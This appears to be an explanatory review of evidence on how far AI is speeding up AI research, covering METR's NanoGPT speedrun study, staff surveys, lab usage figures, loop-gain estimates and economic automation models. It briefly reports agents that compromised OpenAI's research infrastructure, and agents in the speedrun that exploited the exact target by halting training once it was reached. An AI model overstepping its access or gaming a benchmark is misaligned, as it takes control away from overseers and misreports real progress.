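Because agents can now run optimisation experiments by themselves, they can also be compared with people on the same budget. *Expenditure horizon* (METR, 2026) looks for the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR estimated how much human work goes into improvements on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips. Contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes in April 2026. METR asked two of the most prolific contestants how long six of their improvements had taken, and used a language model to estimate the effort behind the rest. It concluded that people need about 16 hours for each further 1% improvement,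 which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

Six AI models then each had up to $10,000 to spend over five days on improving a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when re-tested. Claude Opus 4.8 cut the training time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. At METR's rate, people would have cut it by about 4% for the same money.

The budget at which people overtake the agents depends heavily on the estimated cost of human work, which is very uncertain.

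| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 (METR's estimate) | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Even the middle figures are small next to the roughly $250,000 of labour that people had put into the contest. The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to adopt, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Other ideas exploited the exact target, for example by ending training as soon as the model reached it. METR's setup was also wasteful, with experiments making up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, but METR doubts that a more efficient setup would have raised the maximum gain much.

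The study measures agents working alone, and a person helped by an agent might do much better than either would alone. Laboratories have also released stronger models since July. Some earlier records in the contest already included improvements by agents, which left fewer for the agents in this test to find.

Human contestants needed about the same effort for each 1% cut in training time as it fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. In Jones's equation, that puts β near zero, which would make the return to research enormous. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range, and the contestants' hours don't include the outside research that inspired some of their ideas.

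### The apple-picking model

In *An apple-picking model of AI R&D* (2026), Cunningham and Shetty explain why running an agent ten times would not give a laboratory ten times the gain, even if the agent can beat a person on a $1,000 budget. They assume that agents can find only some kinds of improvement, like a fast picker who can reach only the lower branches of a tree.

Suppose an algorithm has 100 possible improvements of equal size, and today's agents can find ten of them. The agents find those ten cheaply, and spending more on them achieves nothing further. People can find improvements of every kind, so they overtake the agents once the budget is large enough. Earlier work by people uses up easy and hard improvements in equal proportion, so it doesn't change how agents perform relative to people. Earlier work by agents lowers the relative performance of today's agents, because it uses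 up the same kinds of improvements that today's agents can find.

In this model, each new AI system brings one batch of improvements, which is a level effect. For f to be at least 1, each batch must make the next system good enough to reach another batch at least as large.

METR's results partly fit this picture. The agents did well at small budgets and fell behind at large ones, and newer models found improvements that older ones had missed. But the three strongest models kept making gains as budgets rose into the thousands of dollars. Each doubling added a roughly similar amount, so returns diminished quickly but did not reach zero.

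### What technical staff report

Surveys give much higher figures. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but said the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks that were not worth their time before, such as building a nonessential dashboard.

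Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's trial measured a slowdown during a period that included March 2025. The trial involved different people doing different work, but the contrast is a reason to treat the respondents' estimates with caution. METR's own staff, who know this research best, gave the lowest estimates.

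The most quoted figure comes from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which staff estimated that the model made them roughly four times as productive. The card also reports that four of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its supporting tools.

Anthropic did not conclude that progress was four times as fast. According to the system card, doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times as large as the one observed, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessing that a fivefold speed-up of people's work would be enough. If progress rises as a fixed power of labour productivity, the fourfold uplift from the survey makes progress 30% faster on Anthropic's figures and 82% faster on Redwood's.

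Redwood also doubts the fourfold figure. It roughly guesses that AI was speeding up staff by a factor of about 1.55, which it thinks would make progress about 21% faster. METR (2026) had raised similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, criticising the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

### More code and more experiments

Laboratories also publish figures from their own records, which do not depend on anyone's memory. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides model development into engineering and research. It reports that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. For research, it compares people's decisions about how to proceed with those of AI. Claude models released in 2025 made a better decision than the person half the time,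 and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

The amount of merged code can rise eightfold while research output rises much less. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and every project needs a fixed amount of code. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, the researcher could finish only twice as many projects and would merge twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that people now write more code for each project, that the code is more verbose, or both.

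Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concludes from the eightfold rise that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. In a simple calculation using the Cobb–Douglas rule, eight times as much code raises output 2.8-fold if coding takes half of a researcher's time, and twofold if it takes a third. If coding takes a third of the time and only half of the new code is useful, output rises 1.6-fold.

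*My picture of the present in AI* gives reasons to expect a discount of this kind. It says that AI-written code is generally sloppier and less reliable, and that sometimes nobody fully understands how it works. These problems do less damage in research than they would in a bank's software, because experiments are usually small and self-contained.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, doubling about every four weeks. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%. The growth shows that OpenAI's researchers find agents worth much more computing than before, but the share measures an input to research rather than how much research gets done.

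OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. Before June, agents had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, which is about half the daily cost of a junior researcher at the wage in METR's NanoGPT study.

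Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had much more computing power by then, so the agents don't explain the whole increase. The agents mostly did work such as coding and monitoring training runs, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of their output. They succeeded more often than in January, but people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise less than these measures, because the work that is hardest to automate will increasingly slow the rest.

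Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If the tasks are complements, automating the first quarter of them frees people to work on the rest but raises total output by only about a third.

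### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR examined the link between these inputs and the pace of progress from inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, hiring and AI use.

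METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's benchmark index accelerated 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

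METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted evidence, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up was close to METR's, although its public wording suggested otherwise. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic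 risks from Anthropic's models of July 2026 were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

These estimates give a rough loop gain, f. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has made progress 1.8 times as fast. Setting the geometric sum, 1/(1 − f), equal to 1.8 gives an f of 0.44. If growing computing power supplied half of the earlier progress and contributed the same amount afterwards, software progress alone must have sped up 2.6-fold, and f would be 0.62. If the pace rose 1.4-fold instead of doubling, with the same 80% share for AI and all past progress credited to software, f would be 0.24.

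All three calculations assume that progress has settled at a new constant rate, which is unlikely so soon. If progress is still speeding up in response to the help AI already gives, f is higher than calculated. If much of the acceleration came from a one-off boost when researchers adopted coding agents, f is lower.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is more alarmed, and writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But one doubling at one company, with such a wide margin of error, cannot establish the shape of a curve. The doubling does suggest that some earlier forecasts were too cautious. In METR's 2025 pilot survey, superforecasters gave an 8% chance and experts a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029.

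### From productivity to a loop gain

Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate f by multiplying the three links in the loop. They set the first, r, at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each been growing about threefold a year.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. A 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points to the index, so gaining one point takes an improvement of about 15%, continuously compounded. When r is 1, research effort must also rise 15% to produce that improvement, hence their threshold of 15% per point.

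To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as the Mythos Preview survey suggests, each point added about 9%. They do not calculate a loop gain, but their figures imply one of 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. The geometric sum is then about 2.3, so feedback would more than double the eventual effect of a lasting push and then fade.

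The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Gain in research effort per point | Loop gain, f | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 9.1% | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| AI doubles productivity instead of quadrupling it | 4.4% | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| AI raises productivity 1.4-fold, the low end of METR's survey | 2.1% | 0.14 | 1.2 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to labour, which is a third of research effort | 2.9% | 0.19 | 1.2 |
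| r is 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models | 9.1% | 1.07 | no limit |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 19% | 1.13 | no limit |

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high and that labour is only part of research, both of which would lower f. But the gain per point has been rising, so an average since early 2025 understates the gain from the latest point. In a note on the paper, METR researchers Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

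The survey can be checked against spending. Older studies of the trade-off between training better models and running them for longer imply that one extra index point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. Multiplying this value by the share of the research budget spent on running AI gives the response of research effort to capability. For f to reach 0.56, that share would have to be between 29% and 58%. For f to reach 1, the share would have to be 51% at the higher value of an index point. At the lower value, f would stay just below 1 even if the share were 100%.

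No laboratory publishes this share. At OpenAI, coding agents used at most 1% of research computing at the start of 2026, so the average share since early 2025 is very unlikely to have reached 29%. Either the fourfold figure is much too high, or laboratories were spending far less on AI than it was worth to them. Their spending has grown rapidly since then, which is some evidence for the second explanation. The older studies may also not apply well to today's agents.

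All of these estimates apply to research that still depends heavily on people. Chan and colleagues consider what could happen once AI does all of it. They estimate that OpenAI's computing power can produce about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write). In one set of research tasks, AI used about half a million tokens on work that might take a person a day. Dividing the daily total by half a million gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million with a tenfold margin either way.

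To estimate how fast such a workforce could improve AI, they average Ho and Whitfill's historical figures for three fields and get an r of about 1.4. If the first doubling of software quality takes four and a half months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. The calculation leaves out shortages of data and computing power, and the ranges for two of the three fields include values of r below 1. Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are likely getting close.

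### Experiments that would narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill argue that more analysis of old data will not settle the matter and that laboratories should run experiments. A laboratory could randomly assign teams to receive more researchers, more computing power or both. The table shows how much faster each group would progress under four assumptions about how easily labour and computing can replace each other, if labour supplies a third of research effort and computing two thirds. A figure of 1 means no change in speed.

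| Extra inputs | Fixed proportions | Elasticity of substitution 0.5 | Cobb–Douglas | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the labour | 1 | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Ten times the labour | 1 | 1.43 | 2.15 | 4 |
| Twice the computing | 1 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.67 |
| Twice of both | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last three columns differ little when labour doubles, but clearly when it increases tenfold. Suppose luck and skill typically make one team's results about 1.6 times better or worse than another's. A trial that doubled the labour would need more than 1,600 teams per group to have a good chance of telling the second column from the third. With ten times the labour, about 23 teams per group would be enough. Hiring on that scale for an experiment is infeasible, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead, which a laboratory can multiply by giving some teams a larger allowance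 for running agents.

A second experiment would compare a better model with a slightly worse one to measure the gain per point, which Cunningham and colleagues' calibration lacks. A laboratory could randomly assign its researchers to Claude Opus 4.8 or to Opus 4.7, which scores one point lower. If individual researchers' results vary as much as the teams' do in the example above, distinguishing a gain of 15% per point from one of 9% would take nearly 900 researchers in each group. If the models were eight points apart, 14 in each group would be enough.

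Few researchers will agree to work for months with a model that is behind by the larger gap, and this same problem spoiled METR's second trial. The larger gap would also average over eight points, although the most recent one matters most for predicting what comes next. A laboratory could avoid the first problem by giving some teams early access to a new model instead of taking an existing one away.

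Unplanned disruptions can sometimes serve as experiments. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and later restored it with tighter restrictions. In August it added further limits on its Astra models. Over the following week, compute for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell 59%, but other models used about 85% of the freed compute. Such an episode is far from a true input freeze, but it has a clear starting date, so a laboratory that closely tracked its algorithmic progress could look for a change afterward.

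Publishing more data would be cheaper than any trial. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to report how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Outside economists could use the spending figures to estimate both r and how research effort responds to capability, so a few numbers a year could replace much of the guesswork in the calibration.

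Chan and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, propose that governments consider making such reports compulsory. OpenAI also says that companies should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. However, Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers, and publishing a detailed breakdown of research spending might also speed them up. Reporting the breakdown privately to auditors and publishing only the totals would reduce that risk.

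## Evidence from output, investment and automation across the economy

AI laboratories buy chips with money from customers and investors, so better AI can also help fund its own improvement. This revenue loop is slower than the one inside AI research, because customers have to find uses for AI and companies have to build data centres before the money leads to better models.

### Revenue, output and chips

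In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, extra money improves AI in two ways. Some of it pays for training chips and data, which make AI more capable even with the same algorithms. The rest pays for chips that run experiments and AI researchers, which improve the algorithms. Progress keeps accelerating on its own if these two effects and the research loop add up to more than 1.

Suppose the research loop has a gain of 0.5, and making AI 1% more capable raises revenue by 0.5%, which in time buys 0.5% more chips and data. If 1% more chips and data for training make AI 0.6% more capable, training adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the total. If 1% more chips for research also make AI 0.6% more capable, through better algorithms, research spending adds another 0.3. The total is then 1.1, although no single part exceeds 0.5. If revenue responded half as strongly to better AI, the total would be 0.8 and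 the feedback would fade.

The loop already operates at the scale of a single company, which can usually buy more chips without raising their price. According to Benjamin Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026.

A company can grow without raising national output, by winning money that customers used to spend on something else. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue is only about a third of 1% of US output, but if it tripled every year, it would pass the present size of the US economy in a little over five years. The company-level loop must therefore slow down fairly soon unless AI also raises national output, as it does in Davidson and colleagues' network model.

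### Money spent in advance

Investors can pay for chips before AI has earned enough to cover them. Nobody can say exactly how much of the spending depends on expected AI profits, partly because large technology companies also pay for data centres with profits from older businesses. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, attributes both the rise in share prices and much of the construction to hopes of future profits. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes a model based on that spending. In one of the model's milder scenarios, the AI sector grows from roughly 3% of GDP to 8% by 2030.

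Analysts quoted by Fortune (2026) estimated that AI investment and extra spending by people whose technology shares had risen accounted for about a third of US growth in late 2025. If investors lost confidence in AI, both would shrink, and the inputs to AI research would nearly freeze.

The boom has raised output by much less than the amount spent on it. In October 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported a calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that, excluding investment in data centres and information technology, the US economy grew at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of that year. But GDP counts only what a country produces. If a company spends $100 on a US data centre and $70 of that goes on imported equipment, US output rises by $30. A calculation that leaves out the whole $100 but still subtracts the imports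 makes the rest of the economy look weaker than it was.

Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that the 2025 boom gave an outsized boost to demand, including demand for imports. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), Furman estimated that data-centre building had so far contributed about 0.3% of US GDP, or about 0.6% with the effect of the stock market boom included. Furman expects the building to rank among the largest peacetime investment booms in US history, but notes that most of the money goes on imports.

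These figures measure the cost of building AI, and a data centre adds to GDP during construction even if it is never used. The national loop also depends on AI making the rest of the economy more productive. Furman calls the evidence for that "debatable and not large".

### Tasks as weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses the history of automation to estimate how much AI might raise output. The tasks in its model are complements, as in Aghion and colleagues' model, and Jones and Tonetti call them weak links. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

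A tax adviser might spend 12 minutes on each client's forms and 48 minutes talking to the client. Software that fills in the forms ten times as fast lets the adviser see 22% more clients. Software that fills them in instantly raises the gain to only 25%, which is the most that improving form-filling can achieve. To go further, the software has to take over some of the conversation. If it also handled half of that, the adviser could see two and a half times as many clients as at the start.

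How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. The share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers is one piece of evidence that the elasticity is below 1. That share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. Computers became so cheap that they took a smaller share of spending, as Baumol's cost disease implies.

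The table applies their formula to two extreme cases. In one, all the work software does today becomes infinitely productive. In the other, AI does all cognitive work, which they assume is half of what people are paid for, or a third of output.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain in output from infinite software (2% of output) | Gain from infinite cognitive work (a third of output) |
|---|---|---|
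| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

The results for cognitive work are very sensitive to the elasticity. They are also calculated with the amount of other work held fixed, as if the tax adviser took the 12 minutes off instead of seeing more clients. If all workers whose cognitive work AI took over moved to the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be about 48% instead of 19%. Jones has since published a similar calculation in a journal article, which Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises. In that calculation, AI replaces half of all inputs and output again rises 19%, which implies a lower elasticity of about 0.2.

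### What automation did for past growth

To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the machine becomes just as cheap, so the switch brings almost no gain at first. The gain comes later, because machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do.

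Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. At least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have occurred. As with the tax software, the machines would have become nearly free at their old tasks, but the tasks people still did would have limited output.

This result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates, and Jones and Tonetti call that part of the method "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half the estimate, the machines' lead would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and little support would remain for the claim that automation drove most past growth. The numbers are also preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to check its consistency.

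### Two simulated futures

When used to project the future, the model adds feedback. New ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks in both production and research, and higher output pays for more research. The return to research is set at a third, in line with estimates for the whole economy. One simulation has machines improving as fast as they have across private business, and a second has machines everywhere improving as fast as in the computer industry.

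| | AI continues past patterns | The whole economy becomes like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people, in percentage points a year | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| Loop gain | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Income per person in 2040, compared with steady growth | 3% higher | 2.4 times as high |
| Income per person in 2060, compared with steady growth | 13% higher | Infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

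The loop gain in the table is Jones and Tonetti's measure of increasing returns, which plays the same role as f. Long-run growth is again a geometric sum. With population growing 1% a year and a loop gain of 0.95, income per person eventually grows 1% × 0.95/(1 − 0.95), or 19% a year. But growth approaches that rate very slowly, reaching only 2.5% a year by 2075.

An explosion is far off only if AI follows past patterns. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarised a February talk by Jones and Tonetti as predicting a 75-year delay. In the fast case in their March paper, growth is close to 10% a year by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a set of slides from May, raises the growth figure for the fast case to 13%.

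The slow case also changed between versions. In January, Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.5, which gave a loop gain of 1.40 and infinite income after about 178 years. By March the loop gain was below 1 and income no longer became infinite, but the forecast for 2060 fell only from 19% above trend to 13%. Whether feedback in the whole economy is just above or just below the threshold of 1 makes little difference for the next few decades.

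Growth in the very long run depends on whether some tasks will always need a person. If 3% of tasks do, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people themselves improve. If machines can do every task, growth explodes. When AI follows past patterns, the two paths look the same for about 75 years, so economists probably couldn't tell them apart using data from this century.

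### Whether past automation is a guide to AI

Critics object that AI may not behave like tractors and spreadsheets. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that the model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task. Companies, however, have strong reasons to aim research at whichever task is holding them back. The model also has no separate feedback loop in which AI improves AI, and it assumes AI cannot change how difficult research is. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building them.

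Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that AI broke the old trend about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they learned on one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this change. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general labour about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

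In the model, as long as capital's share of income stays constant, automating 1% of the remaining human tasks adds about 1.4 percentage points to growth at an elasticity of 0.3. For the economy to grow 30% a year, as that forecast requires, machines would have to take over about a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year, more than ten times the historical rate. Robots that could learn almost any job might take over tasks that quickly, but factories would have to build them in enormous numbers, and the evidence for rapid progress comes mostly from work done on computers.

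Jones and Tonetti describe their two cases as extremes and expect a mix of the two. That partly answers the critics, since the fast case allows for a sharp break with the past, though it still has no feedback loop specific to AI. Jones is also less attached to the slow case than its prominence suggests. In the San Francisco Fed talk *AI and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) called continued 2% growth the worst case and was persuaded that AI could be different, over 25 years rather than five. Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

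### One-off gains

In the best-known low estimate, Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, or less than 1% in total. The estimate covers savings from AI on a limited set of existing tasks. It excludes the possibility that those savings lead to better AI or faster research, so it describes a one-off gain rather than exponential or explosive growth.

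In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare this kind of level effect to the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. The dynamo and the microscope had longer-lasting effects, because the dynamo led to many further inventions and the microscope improved research. Acemoglu's figure is a reasonable way to estimate the one-time gain from adopting AI, but it cannot show whether AI also improves research.

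Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, or about 7% over a decade. This is at least seven times Acemoglu's estimate, but the gain would still end when adoption does. Windfall Trust's milder scenario adds about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030, which also exceeds the task-based estimates.

### Tests for an approaching singularity

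In 2021 William Nordhaus published a set of tests for whether the economy was approaching a singularity. The tests assume that a singularity would require computing to replace other inputs easily. If computing did this, people would spend a growing share of their money on information as it got cheaper, productivity growth would speed up, and capital would take a growing share of income. Most of the tests came out negative. Capital's share of income and computing's share of all capital were both rising, but so slowly that a singularity would have been about a century away.

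The tests use ordinary economic statistics, so economists could rerun all of them now. The table shows what the figures already given suggest.

| Test | Recent evidence | Points towards a singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | Furman finds any gains from AI small and debatable | Not yet |
| Capital's share of income rises | From 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, in Jones and Tonetti's data | Yes, slowly |
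| Computers' share of income rises | From about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% | No |
| Computing becomes a larger share of all capital | The data-centre boom pushes it up | Yes, but partly because of expectations |
| Spending on AI rises as its price falls | Revenue has grown while the cost of a given score fell about 13-fold a year | Yes, so far |

At the pace since 2000, capital's share would take almost another hundred years to reach 80%. The last row, though more dramatic, is weak evidence because spending on any successful new product rises at first. Computers' share of income also rose in the 1990s before falling. A more informative test would be whether spending on AI keeps rising as a share of income after most companies have adopted it.

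### What companies report

Surveys of executives also suggest that gains so far have been small. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. More than two thirds used AI regularly themselves, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

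Yotzov and colleagues report that the same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. The productivity gain is nearly half a percentage point a year, which is several times Acemoglu's estimate and somewhat below Aghion and Bunel's. It is still a forecast, and most of the executives have seen no effect yet. The survey predates the spread of the latest AI agents, so it may already understate AI's effect in some firms.

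Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that most firms use AI widely but not deeply, mainly by buying subscriptions. Executives reported productivity gains that had not yet shown up in revenue. Most firms had bought little new equipment, unlike in earlier waves of technology. The companies that build and run data centres do most of the heavy investment, and everyone else's subscriptions help to pay for it.

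### Fast feedback in a slow economy

Feedback inside AI research could be strong even if AI's effects on output are weak. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, output would rise by only 1% or 2% if software became infinitely productive tomorrow and nothing else changed. An explosion confined to software could therefore be well under way while GDP hardly moved.

The loops also run at very different speeds. The 178 years in Jones and Tonetti's January calculation come from a loop gain of 1.4 and starting growth of 1.4% a year. In an industry whose algorithms initially improve 100% a year, with β at 1, the same loop gain leads to infinity in two and a half years. Feedback that would quickly dominate growth in such an industry would therefore be too slow to notice at the lower starting rate.

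Use of AI also lags behind its development. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first* notes that earlier technologies showed up in economic data only years or decades later, after businesses had reorganised around them. A laboratory can use a new model in its own research before any customer has access to it.

Research has weak links too, however. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, shows that unless research machines take over new tasks, each further improvement in them speeds up progress less, because their share of the research budget falls.

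Suppose machines do half the tasks in a research field, at the same cost as people, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Making the machines a hundred times better speeds up progress 3.3-fold and cuts their share of spending from 50% to 9%. Infinitely good machines would speed it up only fourfold. AI research may have fewer tasks that are hard to automate than medicine or construction, since most of it happens on computers. National output figures cannot show how many of these tasks remain, because a laboratory could automate the last of them long before there was any effect on the rest of the economy.
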